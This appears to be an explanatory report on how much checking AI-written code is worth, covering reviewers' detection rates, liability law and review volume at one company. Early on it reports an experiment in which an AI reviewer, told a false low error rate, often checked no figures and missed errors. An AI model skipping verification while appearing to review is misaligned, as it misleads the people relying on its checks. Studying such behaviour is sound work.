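If reviewers stop at the first defect they find, the escape rate is only roughly constant. It is 0.60 percent at an error rate of 30 percent, 0.77 percent at 10 percent and 0.84 percent at 2 percent, so slightly more gets through with better models. The other simplifications also matter, because real changes can have several defects, repairs can break something else, and false alarms take up time that the formula leaves out. Lijo also doesn't measure c, the cost of an escaped defect, so the hours in the example show a direction and aren't a forecast.

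In Lijo's experiment, a version of Anthropic's Claude checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. Its instructions set the time for each look-up at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours. It checked more when Lijo gave it a higher error rate, as the theory predicts. But in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine, whereas the formula implies a gradual increase. The results support the theory's general direction but are evidence against the exact formula, at least for that reviewer.

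### When other people bear the cost

Owners often bear only part of the harm from a defect. When the pottery shop's order page leaks an address, most of the harm falls on the customer. This table applies Lijo's formula to an owner who counts only part of the 600 minutes, with the error rate held at 10 percent.

| Cost of an escaped defect to the owner | Threshold | Checking the owner buys per change | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes |
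|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 300 minutes | 1.7% | 8.8 minutes | 17 |
| 120 minutes | 4.5% | 3.9 minutes | 45 |
| 60 minutes | 10% | None | 100 |

An owner who bears only 60 minutes of the loss from each faulty change has no reason to check anything, even though one change in ten is faulty. Skipping the full 12.3-minute check saves the owner about 8 minutes per change, while users lose about 49. Even an owner who knew the error rate exactly and employed excellent reviewers would save time by not using them.

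Software owners will pay to repair visible crashes because crashes lose them sales. But they have little reason to look for defects that mainly hurt other people, and these include many security and privacy flaws. This is a serious problem for the idea that the market will pay for oversight.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Checking can also fall short because the reviewer overestimates the AI. Suppose the error rate is 10 percent but the reviewer believes it is 1 percent. The reviewer spends 0.8 minutes checking each change instead of 12.3 and, with fewer repairs to make, saves about 12 minutes. But ten times as many defects escape, and dealing with them takes an extra 46 minutes per change, for a net loss of about 33.5 minutes.

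In general, a reviewer who believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is loses

k × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per change, provided the believed rate is still above the threshold. Mistakes in the other direction are much cheaper. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes only about 7 minutes per change, so when the error rate is uncertain it is safer to check too much. Companies may be tempted to do the opposite, because a timesheet shows the 12 minutes saved straight away, while the 46 minutes come later and perhaps out of another team's budget.

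Lijo's AI reviewer behaved in much this way. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of the briefs had an error (the real figure was 30 percent), it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs, but missed none when given the true rate. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing. This is weak evidence about people, but it is relevant to companies that use one AI system to review another's work.

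### When checking can safely stop

By the formula, an owner should stop checking once the error rate is below the threshold, but the owner can learn the error rate only by checking. If the rate were exactly at the threshold of 0.85 percent, the chance of finding no defects in n changes would be 0.9915^n, which drops to 5 percent at about 352 changes. An owner therefore needs about 352 consecutive audits without a defect to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the threshold. This number is roughly 3/q0, where q0 is the threshold.

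Those audits have to be thorough, because a missed defect would make the AI look better than it is. With k at 5 minutes, a search that finds 99 percent of defects takes 23 minutes, so 352 audits take 135 hours. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, comfortably below the threshold, has only a 17 percent chance of passing the test by getting through 352 changes without a defect.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who has time to check only some of the statements in an AI-written document. As the document gets longer, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that the whole document is sound, and such a result is especially unreliable when errors are rare. The same would apply to a reviewer who reads parts of a large pull request, so clean results would be especially unreliable when errors are rare enough for an owner to consider stopping the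 checks.

A successful test also covers only one AI system on one kind of task, so a new model or a different kind of change requires a new test. Repeated testing could provide some continuing work for skilled auditors, but in blocks of 135 hours rather than on every change. Owners who bear little of the cost will buy less of this work. The owner with a 10 percent threshold needs only 29 clean audits.

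### Laws and standards that make owners pay

A rule can make the owner pay more of the cost of a defect, which lowers the threshold for checking, or it can require checks regardless of cost. The EU has new laws of both types, and a private standard applies to companies that handle payment cards. None of these rules requires a human reviewer in every case.

| Rule | What it requires or changes | Must a person review the code? | Position in early December 2026 |
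|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Regular security tests and reviews, backed by fines | No | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers pay for certain harm even without fault | No, and it requires no review | National laws due by 9 December 2026, with some countries late |
| Payment-card security standard | Review of custom software before release | No, automated review is enough | Applies to organisations that handle card data |

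The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Their makers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and deal with new ones for a support period that is usually at least five years. They must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security. The Act doesn't specify who or what does the reviewing, and makers of ordinary products can certify their own compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

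The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. These duties create work after a failure is discovered, but do less to fund the search for vulnerabilities beforehand.

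Guidance that the Commission published in July goes further towards making companies pay for that search. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), makers must judge risks against the level of security the law requires, regardless of their own costs or commercial strategy. An owner couldn't use Lijo's threshold to justify not checking. Makers must also consider whether new threats call for new tests, rather than mechanically repeating the same ones. However, the guidance isn't legally binding, and the Act generally excludes software that runs remotely and websites that aren't part of a product. It probably wouldn't cover the pottery shop's checkout or many other web applications that people build with AI tools.

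The Product Liability Directive covers more of these small builders. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, it makes manufacturers of software and AI liable for harm from defective products, even if they weren't at fault. The harm includes property damage, psychological harm and lost or corrupted data. In some cases courts may presume that a product was defective, which helps people who can't inspect the code. According to another law firm, Reed Smith, companies can't use contracts to escape this liability, and failing to provide security updates can count as a defect.

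The Directive takes effect through national laws. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs, and eight other countries had published bills. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Januschewsky works in communications, builds software with an AI coding tool, and was about to begin testing a first app for other people. Under the new rules, the seller of such an app is liable much as the maker of a physical product is.

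The Directive moves some of the cost of a defect from users back to these sellers. They decide how much to check, but a seller who took every reasonable precaution can still be liable, so careful review helps them only if it prevents harm. Most of the countries with laws or bills allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. That defence probably wouldn't cover a flaw like the one in the order page, which an expert could have found.

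But the Directive doesn't cover every loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that companies selling AI agents under their own brand become liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A leaked address may not be covered either, since no data has been lost or corrupted, although data-protection law may apply. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows other claims under national law, based on contract or fault, but these can be harder to win.

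The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, comes closest to requiring code review as programmers understand it. According to PCI SSC, which maintains the standard, it applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data and to others that could affect the security of that data. Version 4.0.1 requires a review of custom software for vulnerabilities before release. Under the text reproduced by WithPCI, an organisation can use people, automated processes or both. If it uses people, the same text requires a reviewer other than the author who knows code review and secure coding, and management must approve the change. An organisation that relies only on tools avoids these conditions, which gives it a small reason to stop using people. Some organisations still choose human review, including Stanford UIT, whose *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, written to comply with the standard,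 requires a knowledgeable reviewer other than the author.

Insurance could strengthen or weaken an owner's reason to pay for checking. An insurer that pays for escaped defects has reason to require proof of review, or to charge more without it, but it is unclear how often insurers do this for AI-written code. If a policy required no proof and covered 540 of the 600 minutes in Lijo's example at a fixed premium, the owner's threshold would return to 10 percent, and the owner would again have no reason to check.

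## How many defects human reviewers find

Lijo's formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the defect. In experiments, many reviewers stop without finding it and feel sure that the code is sound. Detection rates also vary by defect, from 8 to 75 percent in one 2026 experiment, so no single rate describes human review.

### From formal inspections to pull requests

In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, published a procedure called inspection. Members of a small team, each with an assigned role, prepared separately, then met to go through the code and record defects. Someone later confirmed that the author had fixed them. Inspection took a lot of staff time. Most teams now use modern code review, a lighter process built around pull requests. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) describes it as informal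 and based on tools. Reviewers now often read the code alone, between other tasks.

### How researchers measure detection

To calculate a detection rate, a researcher has to know how many defects the code contains, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with planted defects.

Planted defects can be easier to find than real ones, which makes reviewers look better than they are. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this with 12 AI models that reviewed code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that an AI system wrote to look right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) found a bigger gap with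 fuzzers, programs that search for crashes by feeding software many altered inputs. The fuzzers found many planted bugs but none of the 50 known real ones. Neither study tested people, so we don't know how much planted defects overstate human reviewers' ability to find real ones.

Careful planting should narrow the gap. *BuggyMLE* (2026) grades its planted bugs for realism on a five-point scale, from obvious sabotage to faults that resemble honest mistakes. But reviewers in an experiment may also be more alert than usual because they know they are being tested, though they usually don't know the code base, which should make them worse at finding defects.

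Another method is to wait until someone finds the defects. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes the standard technique, SZZ, which starts from a bug fix and uses the repository's history to find the earlier change that introduced the corrected lines. SZZ counts only defects that somebody noticed and fixed. It would also be hard to apply to the pottery shop's order page, because the fix adds a missing check and there is no faulty line to trace.

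A rise in later bug fixes doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more defects, because developers may just be submitting more changes overall. He et al. found that after an AI-labelled change, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The increase in bug fixes therefore mostly reflected greater activity, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

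Researchers can also give people code from before a known fix and see whether they report the problem that the fix corrected. These defects are real, and researchers can measure the rate of false alarms by showing other reviewers the corrected version. The method leaves out defects that nobody has found, and it depends on the "faulty" version actually being faulty. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy designs behaved the same as the correct ones. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the AI reviewers had apparently missed.

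### Thirty hired reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

The best-known experiment on security review is from 2013. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application, a system for managing a website's content. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types:

- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run in another visitor's browser
- cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended
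- SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that the database carries out as a command

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven vulnerabilities. Matthew Finifter, one of the researchers, also reported the experiment in a dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, which describes the reviewers' overall effectiveness as low and the differences between them as large. The conditions were favourable in one respect, because the reviewers only had to look for vulnerabilities and all three types were well known. The order page's flaw is not one of those types, and finding it depends more on knowing how the shop should work.

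Neither experience nor education correlated with how well the reviewers did. With 30 reviewers, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from experience. Still, an auditor's long career may assure an owner of less than the owner expects.

Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, probably because some people report anything suspicious while others report only what they are sure of. An owner who chooses the auditor with the longest list of findings may therefore get more real vulnerabilities, but will also have more false alarms to sort through.

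Ordinary bugs can be hard to find too. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a code change that mishandled an unusual case and was missing a "break" instruction. The researchers varied which of these two defects came first in the list of files. Thirty people found neither defect.

| Defect | Found when it came first | Found when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual case | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
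| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the unusual case was statistically significant. Even so, the order of the files, which is unrelated to how serious a defect is, can greatly affect whether a reviewer finds it.

### People checking AI-written code

Few experiments have measured how many defects people find in AI-written code. The most detailed is reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

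Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far people got:

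| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. The largest drop was between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks they only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work. A rule requiring people to check AI code would have changed little here, because most of those who missed a defect had already done some checking.

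In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, participants still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so managers will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. This differs from the 2013 result, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own ability. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

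The 39 percent figure is a poor estimate for professional reviewers. The participants were 25 years old on average, worked on code with planted defects, and directed the agent themselves instead of reading a colleague's pull request. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Real changes are also much larger than a single function, which would tend to make defects harder to find.

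*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 385 participants decided only whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as the work of a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. The survey and Dissanayake's experiment covered different people and tasks, so both results could be right. But the survey records intentions, and Dissanayake's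 participants had also checked their code and felt confident about it.

### Why reviewers miss defects

Large changes are harder to review. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which the size of a change and its spread across files affected both the load on reviewers and the defects they found. The file-order experiment suggests that this is partly because people pay less attention to what they read last. Fatigue may also contribute, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite research linking it to repeated checking of AI output. It is still unclear how much fatigue lowers the detection rate for AI-written code.

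Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference overstates the benefit of reading slowly. They also spent 62 percent of their time without typing when they succeeded, compared with 43 percent when they failed. The extra pauses may have been for reading and thinking, although people also pause when they lose interest.

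A reviewer who doesn't know what the author meant to do has trouble judging whether the code does it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found most AI bugs easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings of the request, assumptions nobody had confirmed, and unusual cases the AI had left out. A reviewer can ask a human author about a choice, but the person who submits an agent's change may not know why the agent made it. In Rahman's survey, 29 percent of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who did so for human-written changes.

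Polished code makes defects harder to find because it gives reviewers less reason to be suspicious. Clumsy code used to be a rough warning that its author might have misunderstood something, but AI systems can produce tidy code, a fluent summary and passing tests even when the code doesn't do what was requested.

An explanation can also persuade people without making them better judges. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI recommendation to accept or reject each one. Participants trusted the AI most when it gave full explanations, but they followed its recommendations most often, 89 percent of the time, when it gave review comments without the more detailed explanations. The experiment measured agreement with the AI, which is good only when the AI is right.

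### When defects are rare

Suppose a reviewer finds 60 percent of defects and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound changes. The table shows what happens over 1,000 changes as defects become rarer.

| Changes with a defect | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 45 | 57% |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | about 48 | 39% |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | about 50 | 11% |

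The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. The last column falls because there are fewer defects to find, while the number of sound changes that could set off a false alarm hardly changes. In general,

share of alarms that are right = d × q / (d × q + f × (1 − q))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and q is the share of changes with a defect.

When 10 percent of changes are defective, the reviewer finds a real problem about once in every 17 changes. When 1 percent are defective, the reviewer finds one about once in every 167, with about eight false alarms for each real defect found. Each false alarm makes an author stop and explain why the code is fine. After enough of these exchanges, authors take the reviewer's objections less seriously, and the reviewer has good reason to keep vague doubts private, even though a vague doubt may be the only early sign of a subtle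 failure.

Silent approval, or approval without comment, then becomes tempting. At a defect rate of 1 percent, someone who approves all 1,000 changes unread makes the right decision 990 times, while the reviewer who reads them all is right about 947 times. This count ignores how much more harm a missed defect can do than a false alarm, but a team sees the delays and arguments every day.

The reviewer could try to raise fewer false alarms. At a 1 percent defect rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. Reviewers who do this by reporting only what they are sure of will probably report fewer real defects too, as the pattern among the 30 hired reviewers suggests.

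The table may be too optimistic because it keeps the detection rate at 60 percent however rare defects are. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. No published experiment appears to have tested this in code review. If the effect lowered detection to 30 percent when one change in a hundred was defective, only 6 percent of alarms would be correct.

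The nearest evidence comes from the order of the tasks in Dissanayake's experiment. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have made people relax. But the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It also concerns how recently people had seen a failure, rather than how rare failures are. A proper test of rarity would give similar reviewers the same defects among different numbers of sound changes.

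### What reviewers comment on

Many review comments are about how easy code is to read and maintain. In a study of 2,401 review comments from open-source Java projects, more than 42 percent were about making the code easier to understand. Code authors accepted 84 percent of the suggestions of this kind that the researchers examined more closely. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which comments on AI agents' pull requests raised concerns about documentation, code structure, style, testing and security.

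Reviewers can also reject a change without finding anything wrong in its logic. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the most common reasons for rejecting an AI agent's bug fix concerned its relevance. An incorrect fix was the reason in 5.6 percent of cases. Some of the other fixes may also have been incorrect, since a reviewer who has already decided a change is unnecessary has no reason to test it.

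Comments on readability help oversight, because the next person to read the order page is more likely to notice the missing check if the code is short and its names are clear. But reviewers can make a dozen useful comments about names and layout without asking whose orders a customer should be able to see. The number of comments is therefore weak evidence that they looked for subtle failures.

### What helps reviewers find more

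Telling reviewers what to look for takes little effort and often works. Many developers who overlook a well-known vulnerability can find it once they are warned about it. In an experiment with 146 participants, reviewers were much better at finding a flaw in how a program checked its input when they could see how an attacker might exploit it. Many reviewers who could not see such an attack missed the flaw even after a prompt.

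Checklists apply the same idea. They worked well in formal inspections, but their value for finding vulnerabilities in modern code review is less certain. A generic checklist may only remind reviewers to do things they already do, such as running the tests. A question like "who should not be able to open this page?" would be more useful for the pottery shop, but someone has to understand the shop well enough to write it.

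Tests help by exposing defects that reviewers might otherwise miss. Dissanayake's participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed, but a test can find only what its author thought of. If an agent has misunderstood how refunds work, the tests it writes may contain the same misunderstanding, and a reviewer who sees them pass may become more confident without good reason. A reviewer may learn more from writing one test based on the original requirements than from running twenty of the agent's.

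The evidence that smaller changes help reviewers is more mixed than the usual advice to programmers suggests. When di Biase and colleagues split a large change into logical parts, reviewers reported fewer false alarms but did not find more defects. Reducing false alarms is still useful when defects are rare, because most of the problems reviewers report are then false.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers who started from an AI-generated review found more low-severity issues, but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to particular places in the code, which is a problem if a serious defect is elsewhere.

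Feedback looks more promising. Halfway through Dissanayake's experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, but they more often recognised the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain, and one participant said they suspected a trap after the first results. Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, because a missed defect may take months to appear. A company could provide similar feedback by occasionally planting defects in changes, showing reviewers what they had missed, and removing the defects before release.

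A second reader helps most when they notice different things from the first. If each finds 39 percent of defects and their misses are unrelated, together they find 63 percent. But their misses are likely to overlap, because some defects are hard for nearly everybody. In Dissanayake's easiest task, 75 percent of silent defects were resolved, so two independent readers would find about 94 percent. In the hardest task, 8 percent were resolved, and a second independent reader would raise that only to about 15 percent, while the owner paid for twice as much reading. A second reader with different knowledge, such as someone who handles the shop's refunds, might do better than another programmer.

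## How review is divided between people and AI as code volume grows

A company whose AI tools produce more code every month may struggle to have a person review each change. It can add reviewers, ask them to work faster, let AI systems do some of the reviewing, or merge changes that nobody has read. One software company did a mixture of these as its code volume tripled, and it kept unusually detailed records of how human review changed.

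### A company that set out to double its output

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The study used the company's pull-request history and AI usage logs from January 2024 to April 2026, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

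They couldn't simply compare people who used AI with people who didn't, because early adopters were already much more productive. Instead, they compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. In its basic form, the equation is

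log(pull requests) = developer's own baseline + β₁ × uses AI + β₂ × after June 2025 + error

where β₁ measures the effect of AI, provided that adopters' output would otherwise have moved in parallel with their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption. But developers chose when to start, and somebody who took up AI and began working harder in the same month would look just like somebody whom AI had made faster.

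Developers' output rose about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate of the total gain is 1.46 times, although two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects. Unadjusted output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target in the tenth month. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

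This design covers output only. The figures on review are before-and-after trends at one company, with no comparison group.

### Three times the code and one and a half times the reviewers

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed at around half.

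These percentages don't show how the amount of human work changed. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 at the end.

| Pull requests | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |
| With a substantive human review | 390 | 651 | 1.7 times |
| With silent human approval only | 500 | 1,457 | 2.9 times |
| With no human review | 110 | 992 | 9 times |
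| With an AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 190 | 2,604 | 14 times |

The table combines figures that may have different starting dates. The growth in volume is measured from January to April 2025, but He and colleagues don't date the starting percentages, so the table assumes that these also describe early 2025. In a separate count of merged pull requests only, substantive review peaked at about 48 percent before the target, and from that peak the number of substantive reviews would have grown only about 1.3 times. The ninefold growth is also sensitive to its small starting number, and would be less than sevenfold if people had reviewed 85 percent of changes at the start instead of 89.

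Even with these uncertainties, people were commenting on more changes than before, while a much larger number went unread. A company can therefore need more human review work and still have less human oversight of its software.

The extra substantive reviews don't necessarily mean extra jobs, because some of the new reviewers may have been existing employees who had not reviewed before. There were 1.7 times as many substantive reviews but also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer did only about a tenth more on average. This fits the researchers' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

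An approval without comments can follow a careful reading that found no problems, but the company was clearly short of reviewers' time. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that got a substantive review took about 63 hours or more from first edit to merge or closure. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes got a substantive review. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

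Each AI-written change also took more of reviewers' attention. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence of quality

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. As human review declined, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. That share should have risen if the company had begun merging a lot of obviously broken code, so He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that they can't rule out other harms.

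Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can revert the change that caused it. The pottery shop's order page would never appear in these figures, because it works for every customer who opens their own order. Even when a team finds a fault, it may write a correction instead of reverting the change, especially if later work depends on it. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, even a flat revert rate would mean 3.1 times as many failures serious enough to undo.

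The revert rate would also be too coarse to show the loss of human review. Suppose that 1 percent of changes contain a subtle failure and that substantive review catches 40 percent of these, close to the rate in Dissanayake's experiment. Substantive review fell by 18 percentage points, so about 7 more subtle failures would escape in every 10,000 changes. Even if the company found and reverted them all, its revert rate would rise by only 0.07 percentage points, too little to notice in monthly data.

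Reverts would also have stayed flat if AI reviewers had caught whatever people stopped catching, or if human comments had never prevented many reverts. Either explanation would be good for the company's software, but would give the company less reason to keep paying for human review.

### Agent-written pull requests elsewhere

Studies of open-source projects differ widely on how often people review AI agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16 percent had some human participation. Maintainers sometimes read a change without recording a review, so the true human share is probably higher. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent-written pull requests without a review fell from over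 half to about 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the 14 percent for human-written ones.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a rate for each repository and then averaged the rates, so a project that merges thousands of unread changes counts no more than a small, careful one. The first study pooled all the pull requests, so such a project counts thousands of times. The repository average better reflects what a typical project does, while the pooled figure is a better guide to how much unread code exists.

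*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that a minority of developers account for much of the unreviewed code. In open-source repositories for AI research, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that has barely changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30 percent. If more developers work that way, the average could fall quickly even if everyone else's habits stay the same.

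The evidence on effort per change is also mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At He's company, the number of rounds was the same.

The largest differences come from LinearB, which sells AI code review and analysed more than 8 million pull requests from its customers and others. Pearson's *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't* reports that AI-assisted pull requests were 2.6 times larger than human-written ones, and that those written by agents waited 5.3 times longer for a reviewer to start. At He's company, the corresponding differences were about 56 percent for size and 15 percent for the wait, after adjusting for who wrote the change and when. LinearB's raw comparison may partly reflect the kinds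 of teams and tasks that use agents, and the company benefits if readers see review as a bottleneck.

### More code than releases

Code that waits for review doesn't reach users, so a shortage of human attention should create a gap between what developers write and what they ship. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a large gap. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

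Researchers studied three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Adopting all three raised the number of commits, the small batches of edits that developers save as they work, by 180 percent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases by only 30 percent. The number of new applications rose in most of the four app marketplaces that the researchers checked, but total use of new applications didn't increase in any.

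In the researchers' model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How well one can replace the other is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, an assumption made only to simplify the example, the model for one stage is

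output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. With unlimited code it would rise by 26 percent, so there is almost nothing left to gain from writing more. Doubling human effort as well would bring output to about 2.3 times its old level.

This is the best economic argument that AI coding will increase demand for reviewers. When code is abundant, the people who can get it safely to users become more valuable. But the study doesn't separate review from other pre-release work, such as testing or deciding what to ship. It also measures how much effort people put into each stage with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and a company can change how much effort a stage requires. He's company got past its bottleneck largely by requiring less human effort for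 each change, and the share of pull requests it merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent.

A project can also restrict how much code comes in. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in February 2026 that OpenClaw, an open-source AI project, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the maintainers' time, but few companies paying for AI tools to increase output will want to do the same.

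### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a program for running JavaScript software, downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, a language that rules out several kinds of memory error that kept recurring in Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of an Anthropic model. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and would have taken a small team a year.

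The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, a person would have to read 63 lines a minute without sleeping. Sumner instead supervised the process that produced the code. Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, Sumner started the full run.

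For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the new code. At least two other copies, which saw only the changed lines and not the first copy's reasoning, were told to find errors. Another copy then made the corrections. In one case the reviewers found code that passed the compiler's checks but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner looked for problems in the agents' output and usually changed the instructions that had caused them rather than fixing the code by hand.

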